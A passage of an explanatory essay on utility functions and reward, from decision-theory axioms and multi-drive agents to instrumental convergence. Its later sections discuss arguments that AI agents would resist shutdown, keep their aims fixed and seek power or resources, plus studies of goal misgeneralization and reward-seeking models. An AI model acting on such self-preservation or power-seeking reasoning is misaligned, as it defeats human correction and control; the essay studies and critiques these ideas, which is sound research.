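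Allport took such cases to show that a means can become an end, but they have other possible explanations. The banker's learned J for being at sea may be out of date, like the miser's for money, and he has had no voyages since to correct it. Or the sea may always have given him something besides wages, such as company or excitement, which he still wants. Habit is a less likely explanation for him, because a habit needs a cue and he misses the sea while sitting in a bank. It fits the craftsman better, because the tools in front of him can act as the cue.

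Outcome devaluation alone can't distinguish these explanations. A rat that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants shows that an action can outlast the reason for it, but not that the rat has come to value pressing. As with the miser, the test is whether the rat would still press after long experience of getting nothing for it. The goal patterns would need the same test, since people may like them only as signals of a correct answer.

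## Can one utility function describe a whole agent?

Allport's banker may long for the sea because it has become part of his U, or because his learned J for it is out of date. Both explanations assume that he has a utility function, which can mean several things. An observer might mean only that he behaves *as if* he were maximising some utility. A decision theorist might mean that his preferences must fit a utility function if he is rational. Werbos meant a working part of the brain that scores the state of the world and guides what the rest of the brain learns.

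A utility function could describe an agent's behavior without being represented inside the agent. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman compared people making economic choices to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he knew the geometry of every shot although he has never studied it. Hayden and Niv (2021) point out in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that most economists leave open whether utility exists in the brain or is only a convenient description.

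### Foolish behaviour and ruts

Werbos answered two common objections to his view. The first is that people do too many foolish things to be optimisers. He replied that brains have limited computing resources, and that no brain or realistic computer will ever learn to play a perfect game of chess.

The other objection is that optimisers get stuck. A learner that makes small changes and keeps the ones that help will stop when no small change helps, even if a very different policy would be much better. The hungry woman, for example, keeps to the berries and never tries the ladder. Werbos agreed that this happens to brains, and wrote that everyone is in a rut to some degree. He thought brains partly escape by learning to be more creative in the options they try. He dismissed guarantees that some search methods will eventually find the best policy, because the search would take astronomically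 long on a realistic problem.

But if foolish behaviour is only weak evidence against his theory, sensible behaviour is also only weak evidence for it, so stronger evidence has to come from how the brain works.

### Does some utility function fit any behaviour?

Suppose the woman chooses between two pieces of fruit by taking the nearer one if it is at least two steps closer, and the riper one otherwise. An apple is one step away, a riper pear is two steps away, and a still riper peach is three steps away. She takes the pear over the apple and the peach over the pear, but the apple over the peach. No utility function that gives each fruit a fixed score can fit these choices.

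An observer could keep the utility function by letting the apple's score depend on what else is available. But every behaviour, even a falling stone's, fits some utility function, because the observer can assign 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Hayden and Niv warn about this circularity. If an option's value can depend on anything that has just happened, value explains no more than a list of recent events and choices would.

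The as-if claim therefore has content only if the observer decides in advance what utility may depend on, then uses the utilities inferred from some choices to predict others. For example, if each fruit has a fixed score, her first two choices imply that she will take the peach over the apple. She doesn't, so this version of the claim is false.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit a utility function when outcomes are uncertain. Their theorem is about *lotteries*, which give each outcome a known probability, and it has four axioms:

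- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. The woman's rule violates this.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers a peach to an apple must also prefer a coin flip between a peach and a pear to a coin flip between an apple and a pear.
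- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The diner who was indifferent between a hamburger and an 80 per cent chance of steak had found such a mixture.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate anything, so it can't show that a brain contains a utility function. Unless rationality requires all four axioms, the theorem also doesn't show that every rational agent's preferences must fit a utility function.

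The usual argument for transitivity is that someone can exploit an agent who violates it. Suppose the woman starts with the peach and will pay a penny to exchange any fruit for one she prefers. She pays to exchange the peach for the apple, the apple for the pear, and the pear for the peach. She now has the peach again and is three pence poorer.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is harder to defend. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) cites the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared at all. It also notes that in 1962 Robert Aumann developed a utility theory that does not assume completeness.

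Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose a student can't rank a career in law against one in music, and still can't when the law firm offers her an extra £100 a year. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra £100 would have made her prefer law.

She could also be exploited if she exchanged law with the £100 for music, and then music for law without the £100. She has no preference against either exchange, but together they leave her worse off. She can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. This rule requires some memory, but she doesn't have to rank law against music. So an agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable.

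She may still miss opportunities. Say she judges every offer by money and satisfaction, and prefers a change only if it improves both. A coin flip will decide which of two offers she gets. Heads brings 3 more units of money and 1 less of satisfaction, and tails brings 1 less of money and 3 more of satisfaction. Neither offer improves both, so she may refuse whichever one she gets. But if she accepted either one, she would gain an average of 1 unit of each.

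She can get this benefit by choosing a plan before the coin lands and keeping to it. She then acts as if she had set an exchange rate between money and satisfaction, at least for these two offers. An agent that plans ahead therefore has a reason to settle some of its trade-offs, but it doesn't follow that every rational agent must start with a complete ranking of everything.

### What it takes to add rewards up

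The theorem lets us assign a utility to a whole week of dinners, but a controller adds up utility one step at a time. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences fit this description.

The four axioms are enough to construct some reward, since each event can earn the change it makes to the utility of the whole history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has ever happened. A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest event, and it requires a fifth axiom. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same event t before both. The difference in utility between them must then shrink by a factor that depends only on t:

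u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The factor γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r such that, for any later history h,

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This is the sum inside the Bellman equation, except that the discount factor may vary from one event to another.

A taste for variety violates the fifth axiom. Suppose the woman prefers a peach to an apple, but after eating a peach she would rather have an apple. Eating the first peach has reversed the sign of the difference in utility between the two futures, and multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't do that. So a reward that depends only on the fruit she is eating now can't express her taste, but a reward can if the state also records what she ate last.

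### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one version of the problem, a designer specifies a set of acceptable policies, and the reward has to make all of them equally good and every other policy worse.

Suppose a robot passes two trees, one after the other, and should pick fruit from exactly one of them, leaving the other for the birds. It knows which tree it is at, but not what it did at the last one. The total reward is a number for what it does at the first tree plus a discounted number for what it does at the second. Whatever those numbers are,

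J(pick, leave) + J(leave, pick) = J(pick, pick) + J(leave, leave)

because both sides contain the same four numbers. If the two acceptable policies are worth 10 each, the two unacceptable ones add up to 20. At least one of them is therefore worth 10 or more, so no reward can make both of them worse.

In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. They also tested random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, a Markov reward could not express some of the tasks. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

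A designer can still make any single policy the best one by rewarding exactly the actions it takes, just as one can fit a utility function to a falling stone. Problems arise when a task allows several policies, or when the same reward has to work in several environments. Abel and colleagues proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each environment but no single reward that works in all of them.

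Giving the robot a memory solves the problem of the two trees. So does giving it two scores, one for fruit picked and one for fruit left, and requiring at least one of each. Miura (2022), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that several rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies.

Limits on averages cause a different problem. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as it can while keeping its average safety margin at zero or above. Plan A earns 1 with a margin of 0, plan B earns 5 with a margin of −2, and plan C earns 0 with a margin of +2. The company prefers A to B because B's margin is below zero. But a coin flip between B and C has an average margin of 0 and earns 2.5 on average, while a coin flip between A and C earns only 0.5. Mixing each plan with C therefore reverses the company's preference, which violates independence.

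Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this kind can also violate continuity, so the reward hypothesis doesn't cover them. People do set limits like the company's, and the reward hypothesis is false as a description of what those people want. One could still call the company's goal irrational, since it lets a safe plan offset a dangerous one.

### One reward or several?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the bolder proposal that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. This reward is a single number, which they held can represent a weighted combination of several objectives.

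Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that weighted combinations can't select some good compromises. Suppose an animal can get 10 units of food, 10 units of water, or 4 units of each. If the weights on food and water add up to 1, one of the first two options always scores at least 5, while the balanced option scores 4. So no choice of weights selects the balanced option, although an animal that needs both might be better off with it.

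This is a good argument against weighted sums, but a single reward doesn't have to be one. Suppose the animal starts 10 units short of both food and water, and its drive is the straight-line distance from its set points, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model. Its drive would be 10 after taking only food or only water, and about 8.5 after the balanced option. The balanced option reduces drive the most, so it gives the largest reward.

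A stronger example from Vamplew and colleagues is an agent with strict priorities, for which any gain in safety outweighs any amount of food. These preferences violate continuity, and in general no single number can represent them. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with separate rewards can learn about all of them at once, which lets it adapt quickly when their relative importance changes.

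In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues compared the two designs directly. A simulated animal lived on a grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. It had an internal level for each of the four resources. Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. The animal could see only its immediate surroundings and its own levels, and it had one lifetime of 30,000 steps to learn.

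One version of the animal had a single neural network, which received Keramati and Gutkin's reward for reducing the animal's total drive. The other had four smaller networks, each with a reward for just one need. All four networks scored every possible move, and the animal made the move with the highest total. If the thirst network scores left at 3 and right at 1, and the hunger network scores them at 0 and 4, the animal goes right. Both versions had roughly 1.1 million adjustable parameters.

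The researchers tried periods of random exploration of up to 10,000 steps at the start of life, and the single network improved with longer periods. The four networks did as well as the best single networks, or better, with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that this is because each network learns from where the others take the animal. When the hunger network moves the animal to the right, the thirst network learns what is there.

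Halfway through the animals' lives, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the animals had experienced. Animals with a single network then had trouble keeping the other three levels steady and didn't clearly recover, while those with four networks coped well.

However, the two versions had somewhat different objectives. Suppose one level is 3 units short and another is 1 unit short. Under the formula the researchers used, correcting the smaller shortage lowers the total drive from 9.06 to 9, so the single network gets a reward of only 0.06, while the separate network for that need gets 1. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the different reward rather than from having separate learners.

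The animal with four networks also has a kind of common scale, because it adds the networks' scores together before it moves. But no part of it computes a single utility for the animal's whole condition, so an observer might describe its behaviour quite well with one utility function and still be wrong about how it works. A later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), suggests that the advantages of this design may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves".

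### Does the brain use a common scale?

Hayden and Niv argue that brains don't normally choose by assigning each option a value on a common scale and comparing the numbers. Someone choosing between an orange and a car only needs to know whether they are thirsty or have to travel. When the options are more alike, such as two pieces of fruit, people can use shortcuts like comparing distance first, and ripeness only if the distances are similar. These shortcuts can produce the kinds of inconsistency people show.

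Different ways of measuring someone's values also give different answers, which is hard to explain if the brain looks up a stored number. Many neurons become more active when an option is more valuable, but valuable options also attract attention and produce more vigorous movements, so the neurons may be responding to attention or movement instead. Hayden and Niv propose that animals often learn directly what to do, without learning what each option is worth. In the terms of a learning controller, such animals would have an actor but no stored values.

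Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that such an actor still needs values in order to learn. The standard method makes an action more likely in proportion to the total reward that follows it. The woman's immediate reward for picking up the ladder is 0, so she would never learn to fetch it from immediate reward alone. She needs the discounted total of 8.1, which is an estimate of long-run value even if she forgets it right after learning from it. This requirement is easy to miss in many experiments because each choice leads straight to its reward, so the immediate reward and the long-run value are the same.

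This reply depends on the assumption that animals learn to maximise total reward, and Fox and Loewenstein think researchers should examine that assumption more closely. Hayden and Niv were also discussing the value of single items, not J. But adding up rewards of different kinds requires a common scale, so if the assumption is right, animals still need one during learning.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that many researchers associate with value, affects choices. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites work using electrical stimulation to show that values encoded there causally affect choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, concluded that the region helps to compare values. But *Medial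 orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off one part of the region did not affect choices. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, studies that damaged or inactivated the region have produced conflicting results, and several other regions also represent value and affect decisions.

Even clear evidence that a brain region affects choices between two juices would not show that it represents the value of everything an animal cares about. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, review evidence that the same brain regions respond to money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. In one study, brain activity tracked the rate at which people traded money for looking at attractive faces. But Walasek and Brown argue that there is no universal scale, and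 that people compare options only with respect to a more specific value, which depends on their present goals and needs.

Werbos's theory could be true even if the brain doesn't store a value for every object, because his U scores the state of the whole world. The theory requires a single score from which the brain learns, and there is better evidence for this than for the claim that people consult such a score whenever they make a choice.

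### Can an agent make its own ends?

So far, the utility function has been something that an agent either has or lacks. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks how an agent could choose what to value. His agent picks a goal g and gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching it. It picks the goal with the highest *expected prediction error* (EPE), which is the discounted total of the prediction errors it expects on the way:

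EPE = E[ δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … ] = J(g) − Ĵ(g)

Each δ is the prediction error at one step. J(g) is the value the agent would get by pursuing the goal, and Ĵ(g) is its current estimate of that value. The second equality holds if the estimate stays fixed while the agent pursues the goal, because the intermediate estimates then cancel, as the potentials do in reward shaping. The agent is therefore attracted to goals that will give it more value than it expects.

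Suppose the woman has eaten and is looking for something to do. She knows that walking to the shed is worth 0.9 and that jumping over the tree is worth 0, so both have an EPE of 0. She estimates the value of climbing to the top branch at 0.2, but with some practice it would be 0.6, so its EPE is 0.4 and she climbs. Once her estimate reaches 0.6, climbing no longer attracts her and she looks for another goal. She can't cheat by declaring everything rewarding, because her estimates would also rise and the EPE would return to 0.

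But to choose the climb, she has to expect that her estimate is too low, and an agent that knew this could just correct the estimate. She would need separate evidence that she is likely to improve, such as her recent progress at similar things. Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

He cites an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds could fetch a pencil within easy reach or one they had to jump for. Most took the easy one when adults told them to get a pencil, but they tended to jump when adults suggested making a game of it. This fits the idea that children choose goals they can learn from, though they may just enjoy jumping.

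Gershman also points out that one can rewrite any agent of this kind as an ordinary agent with a single objective by enlarging the state to include the agent's current goal and value estimates. The woman's state then becomes "under the tree, trying to climb it, and expecting 0.2" instead of "under the tree". Her goals change, but the rule for scoring them, which she didn't choose, stays the same. Keeping the two levels separate has a practical advantage: once she has picked a goal, she can plan in the smaller state space and ignore the question of what to want.

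In *Choosing Ends* (1994), the philosopher David Schmidtz described a different way to acquire ends. He called an end *maieutic*, from the Greek word for midwifery, if a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. Suppose a student wants a purpose to devote her life to, and chooses law as a means to having one. She won't have that purpose until she comes to care about law for its own sake.

Law is then more than a subgoal, though she didn't start with it as an end. In control terms, her old U led her to take an action that changed her U. Gershman's agent loses interest in a goal once it has nothing more to learn from it, whereas Schmidtz's student succeeds only if her interest lasts. Suppose she later finds that medicine would have given her just as strong a sense of purpose for less work. She would then have a reason to switch only if law were still a subgoal.

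## Do different utility functions lead to the same subgoals?

The hungry woman fetches a ladder to reach fruit, and her neighbour might fetch it to clear a gutter or rescue a cat. They value different outcomes but share a subgoal. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a few subgoals would help with almost any final aim. If so, we could predict part of what an agent will do without knowing its utility function.

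Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called such subgoals "drives", tendencies that an AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea *instrumental convergence*. He combined it with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom argued that even a highly capable agent that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would have reason to stay in operation, keep its aims unchanged and gain resources.

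### From a final aim to a shared subgoal

Omohundro's main example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a chess-playing robot. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the case for self-protection to this: if the goal is to play good chess, and a robot that is off plays none, the robot should try to stay on. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The robot's utility depends on the chess it will play later.
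2. It will play more good chess if it stays on than if somebody turns it off.
3. It can predict this, and it can do something to stay on.
4. Staying on gains it more than resisting costs.

The one-sentence version contains only the first two premises. The first premise is false for a robot that cares only about its present move, and the fourth is false for a robot that would have to give up a hundred games to save ten. Survival may also matter less to software than to animals. Bostrom pointed out that a program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy.

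The argument for keeping aims unchanged is that an agent judges its future by its current utility function. Suppose someone offers the woman a pill that would make her care only about counting leaves. She would then leave both the fruit and the berries uneaten. Judged by her present U, her prospects would fall from 8.1 to 0, so she refuses. The argument applies only to final aims. As Bostrom noted, an agent will routinely change its subgoals when it learns something new.

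Both writers listed exceptions, in which an agent may change its own final aims. It may adopt a new one, such as keeping its promises, so that others will trust it with a bargain. It may delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of storage and will probably never affect a decision. It may also have aims about its own aims, like the student who wants to come to care about law.

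The argument for gaining resources adds the premise that more energy, matter or computing power would help with almost any goal. Even a modest goal may not limit how much an agent wants. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less expected utility than the last, but the agent keeps going if it can get resources without giving anything up and has nothing better to do. Bostrom accepted that gathering more may not be worthwhile when resources are hard to get or rivals already hold them.

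### Two doors

These arguments don't establish what share of possible aims would favour a given subgoal. That share can be calculated exactly in a very small example. An agent stands before two doors and can't come back after going through one. The left door lets it choose between end states A and B, while the right door leads only to C.

If we know nothing about the agent's aims, we can treat all six rankings of the three states as equally likely. A or B comes first in four of them, so the left door is best for two utility functions in three. If it led to 99 end states instead of two, it would be best for 99 in 100. By the same reasoning, most rankings favour survival if being off counts as a single end state and a working agent can reach many others.

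The agent goes left if it wants A and right if it wants C, so it doesn't need to value keeping its options open. The two-thirds figure is what an observer should expect without knowing which outcome the agent wants.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves much more general results of this kind. It defines an agent's *power* in a state as, roughly, the best reward the agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose each end state's utility is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This average is then 1/2 behind the right door and 2/3 behind the left, where the agent can choose the better of two states.

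Turner and colleagues compare reward functions by starting with any one of them and rearranging which state gets which number. For example, the numbers 10, 6 and 1 can be assigned to states A, B and C in six ways, and four of these make the left door best. They proved that, under certain conditions, at least as many arrangements favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the alternative, whatever the starting numbers.

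The main condition is a kind of symmetry in which the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after the other, with different states filling the same roles. Few environments meet this condition exactly. A second theorem is easier to apply, but it covers only agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only where they end up matters.

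Turner and colleagues applied this second theorem to the video game Pac-Man, without its usual scores. In their example, going left takes the player straight into a ghost and a "game over" state, while other directions keep thousands of end states within reach. So under most ways of assigning rewards to the states, it is best not to go left. A short-sighted agent might behave differently. If the reward just behind each door is random, an agent that counts only that reward is equally likely to prefer either door, no matter how many end states lie beyond it.

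Both theorems assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite environment it can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing something like the goal can redirect the agent towards different outcomes.

The assumption that every arrangement of the rewards counts equally is harder to justify. Most arrangements in Pac-Man would reward arbitrary pictures on the screen, and hardly anyone would build an agent to pursue those. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers try to choose good reward functions, but thought it might be hard to find ones that don't favour harmful power-seeking. They also had no formal account of when an agent that gains power takes it away from others.

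### How strong is the tendency?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argued that Bostrom moved too quickly from the claim that resources would help an agent achieve its aims to the claim that the agent should pursue them. A billion pounds would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to make a billion, because it would take years and they would probably fail. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to gather resources on the way.

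This objection concerns the fourth premise. Even a modest loss of utility along the way can make a large difference. Suppose again that each end state's utility is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but going through the left door lowers the agent's utility by 0.2. The left door is then best only 47 per cent of the time, down from 67. One could reply that a superintelligent agent would lose little utility by gathering resources. Gallow answers that the size of the loss depends on what the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes it is small is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

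Gallow then considered an agent whose desires are completely random. On a menu of n acts, a bias towards an act means that its chance of being the best choice is greater than 1 in n. Gallow found a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve the agent's desires and acts that allow more choices later.

Such a bias can be very small. Suppose an agent can have A, have B, or toss a coin to get C or D, and all four utilities are again random between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two utilities, so it is less likely than A or B to be very good or very bad. It is the best choice 29 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if there were no bias, while A and B are each best 35 per cent of the time.

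Gallow found no bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. The apparent conflict with Turner and colleagues comes largely from how each sets up the decision. Gallow's agent has desires about whole possible worlds, including worlds in which it no longer exists. If it makes a single choice between a world in which it survives and one in which it doesn't, random desires favour each half the time. Survival has an advantage when it leads to further choices, as the left door does.

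Gallow's results therefore support Bostrom's argument about preserving aims and are consistent with the two-door example. But an act that allows more choices need not protect the agent or bring it resources, so the results don't establish a general tendency to seek power in the ordinary sense. Gallow concluded that they give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

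### When is power the better choice?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raised five challenges to the leading theorems. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agreed that the existing theorems depend on narrow assumptions, but tried to show that there is still some truth in the idea that agents pursue power by default. Tarsney's agent maximises expected utility over a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in a final outcome. Its utility function can score the outcomes in any way, so the results don't require utility to be a sum of rewards at each step. Bowling and colleagues showed that many preferences can't be expressed as such a sum.

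Tarsney found that power is a shared subgoal in this setting, but that knowing this often doesn't help predict what an agent will do. Many pairs of options can't be ranked by power without some information about the agent's final aims.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can accept a guaranteed choice between the first two, or it can bid for a choice among all ten. The bid succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the agent with the tenth outcome. If only one outcome is any good to the agent, and each is equally likely to be that one, the bid is better in 80 per cent of cases. If five outcomes would satisfy it equally well, the guaranteed choice is better in 42 per cent of cases and the bid in 22 per cent, with the rest tied. So we need to know how many outcomes would satisfy the agent before we can say which option it will probably choose.

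This matters less when the bid is very likely to succeed. If the agent's best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst has a utility of 0, a bid that gives it total control with a probability of 0.95 has an expected utility of at least 0.95, whatever the agent wants. No other option can be better by more than 0.05. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Even then, an agent that already has almost everything it wants may prefer not to take the risk.

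Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument that such agents would be catastrophically dangerous. That argument also depends on the premise that designers can't be confident they have removed the tendency before they release a system, which Tarsney considers an open question.

### Fetching cocoa without breaking the eggs

If many agents need the same resources, they may fight over them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) were more hopeful. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, they argued that a subgoal differs in kind from a final goal because it comes with an implicit constraint not to wreck the rest of the plan.

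In their example, someone's only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. There is no cocoa in the cupboard, so getting some becomes a subgoal. But the cocoa is useless if the baker smashes the eggs while rushing to the shop or comes back to a melted oven.

In control terms, this restraint comes from J, which is lower in a state with cocoa and broken eggs than in one with cocoa and whole eggs. Suppose having the cocoa and all the other ingredients is worth 9. Walking to the shop takes two steps. Running takes one, but carries a one-in-four chance of smashing the eggs, which would mean no cake. At a discount factor of 0.9, walking is worth 0.81 × 9 = 7.3 and running is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 9 = 6.1, so the baker should walk.

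A helper who receives only a pseudo-reward of 1 for getting the cocoa would run, because running is worth 0.9 and walking is worth 0.81. The helper's restraint therefore depends on how the controller represents the subgoal. A reward function can lose this restraint in the same way, because reward functions often mix people's ends with their means, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*.

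Wentworth and Lorell next imagined a chef whose final aim is the long-term success of a restaurant. It makes sense for this chef not to waste ingredients or damage tools, because the chef doesn't know what later customers will order, and to put the eggs back where other chefs working towards the same aim will look for them. All the chefs need clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cares only about one cake might grab these things first, but a chef who cares about the restaurant will leave them for whoever needs them and may even clean a counter for someone else.

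Wentworth and Lorell compared this behaviour to *corrigibility*. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down and doesn't work against them.

### Does the restraint cover anyone outside the plan?

The chefs share a final aim, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that a chef might be quite willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. The driver's losses lower the chef's J only if they affect the restaurant, for example because the driver brings customers. Otherwise, the chef has no reason to leave the driver any money or fuel that the restaurant could use.

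They suggested that instrumental convergence could extend the restraint to outsiders. If nearly everyone's plans depend on the same few resources, an agent that avoids interfering with those resources will avoid interfering with most people's plans, whatever their final aims. They then proposed building an agent with no final aim at all, only goals that carry the constraints of subgoals.

One reader replied that such an agent would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, because these are useful for almost anything, and asked why it would respect anyone else's aims. Wentworth and Lorell answered that the constraints would forbid this if doing so interfered with the subgoals of many different final aims. The agent might still build batteries and robots on a large scale, but it would leave them available for other plans.

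This reply doesn't explain why an agent would follow the constraints when it could gain by breaking them. The restaurant chef follows them because broken tools and missing plates hurt the restaurant. An agent with no final aim has no such reason, so its designers would have to give it the constraints directly. Another reader asked what such an agent would be optimising.

Other replies questioned how far the protection would reach. One pointed out that the constraints on a chef do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Another noted that a head chef may close the restaurant for renovation, which disrupts the other chefs' work even though it serves the aim they share. Several replies discussed law enforcement and war, where success may require an agent to obstruct someone else's subgoals.

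Constraints strict enough to prevent harm might also paralyse the agent, so one reader suggested using internal prices instead. An agent planning a large project could charge itself for every resource it uses and every kind of damage it causes, and go ahead only if the benefit exceeds the total price. Wentworth and Lorell accepted this as another way to express their idea, with the agent respecting "property rights" that many different aims would lead to. But someone still has to decide whose losses the prices include. The agent will ignore the taxi driver's losses if the prices leave them out.

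The last reply argued that the restraint would disappear once an agent gained a decisive advantage over everyone else. Bostrom had made a similar point in 2012. An agent that wants digits of pi might promote human welfare while that was the best way to get them, but it would stop as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity.

Wentworth and Lorell suggested training an AI system to solve problems together with copies of itself or other systems, to see whether it learns this restraint. This could show whether it learns to put the eggs back for the other chefs. To find out how it treats the taxi driver, researchers would also have to include agents whose success doesn't contribute to the shared task.

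## Do trained AI systems have values behind their subgoals?

We know which of the restaurant chef's goals are means because the example specifies the chef's final aim. A trained AI system comes with no such information. An engineer can read U directly in Werbos's controller, but in most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a separate program calculates the reward and uses it to adjust the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network does. The reward usually stops when training ends. No code in the finished network specifies its utility, so researchers have to infer what it pursues, if anything, from its behaviour or internal activity.

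### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a network with reward does not by default make it want reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts fruit in a basket. Training strengthens the circuits that make it reach for nearby fruit. Those circuits have to represent fruit but don't have to represent reward.

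This is why a learner that has never pressed the reward button in the shed may never start. Turner added that a robot able to foresee the effects of pressing it might deliberately avoid it, because the reward would train it to press buttons instead of picking fruit. The woman refuses the leaf-counting pill for the same reason. Turner also pointed out that people avoid drugs they expect to enjoy, but this is weak evidence about trained networks because reward is probably only one of several things that shape a human brain.

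The opposing view is that enough training will produce systems that do seek reward. A network's *grader* is the program or person that scores its output. A network that works out what its grader scores highly has a strategy that can succeed on every task, while a habit such as reaching for fruit succeeds on only a few. A language model has also been trained on text about how developers train such models, so it can predict what will earn reward without first discovering it by trial and error.

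*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several similar motives just as seriously. For example, a model that wanted its developers to choose it for release would also work for high scores during training. Developers therefore can't tell from a high score alone which of these motives produced it.

### The coin and the keys

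Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed early on that a learned aim can match the reward throughout training and then diverge from it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles. They rewarded the agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided the obstacles skilfully, so it had not lost its ability to play.

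Running right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not favour either. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it. However, designers can only do this if they have already thought of the difference between the two goals.

In another of their experiments, an agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were more chests than keys, so every key was worth collecting as a means of opening a chest. When the researchers tested the agent with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it could never use, which delayed it in opening the last chests.

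The agent resembles Langton's miser, but long experience would not settle its case as it could his, because further training can change any of the network's weights, including any that act as a utility function. If the agent stopped collecting spare keys after more training, we would not know whether it had corrected its estimate of how useful they are or had stopped valuing them as an end. It may also have no such estimate or end, only a learned tendency to pick up keys, like a rat with a habit.

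The designers of this game rewarded only the chests, but Marklund and colleagues say that many reward functions mix means with ends. A system trained on such a function may also learn to pursue a means because the function rewards it directly.

### Whose preferences does a model follow?

Separating reward from intention is harder in a language model than in CoinRun, where researchers can simply move the coin. Whenever the grader rewards what the user wants, a model whose goal is to please the grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what the user asked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two goals by changing what models believed about the grader.

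They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards double quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer single ones. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The choice makes no difference to whether the code works. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The measure was

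grader gap = (rate of double marks when the grader prefers them) − (rate of double marks when users prefer them)

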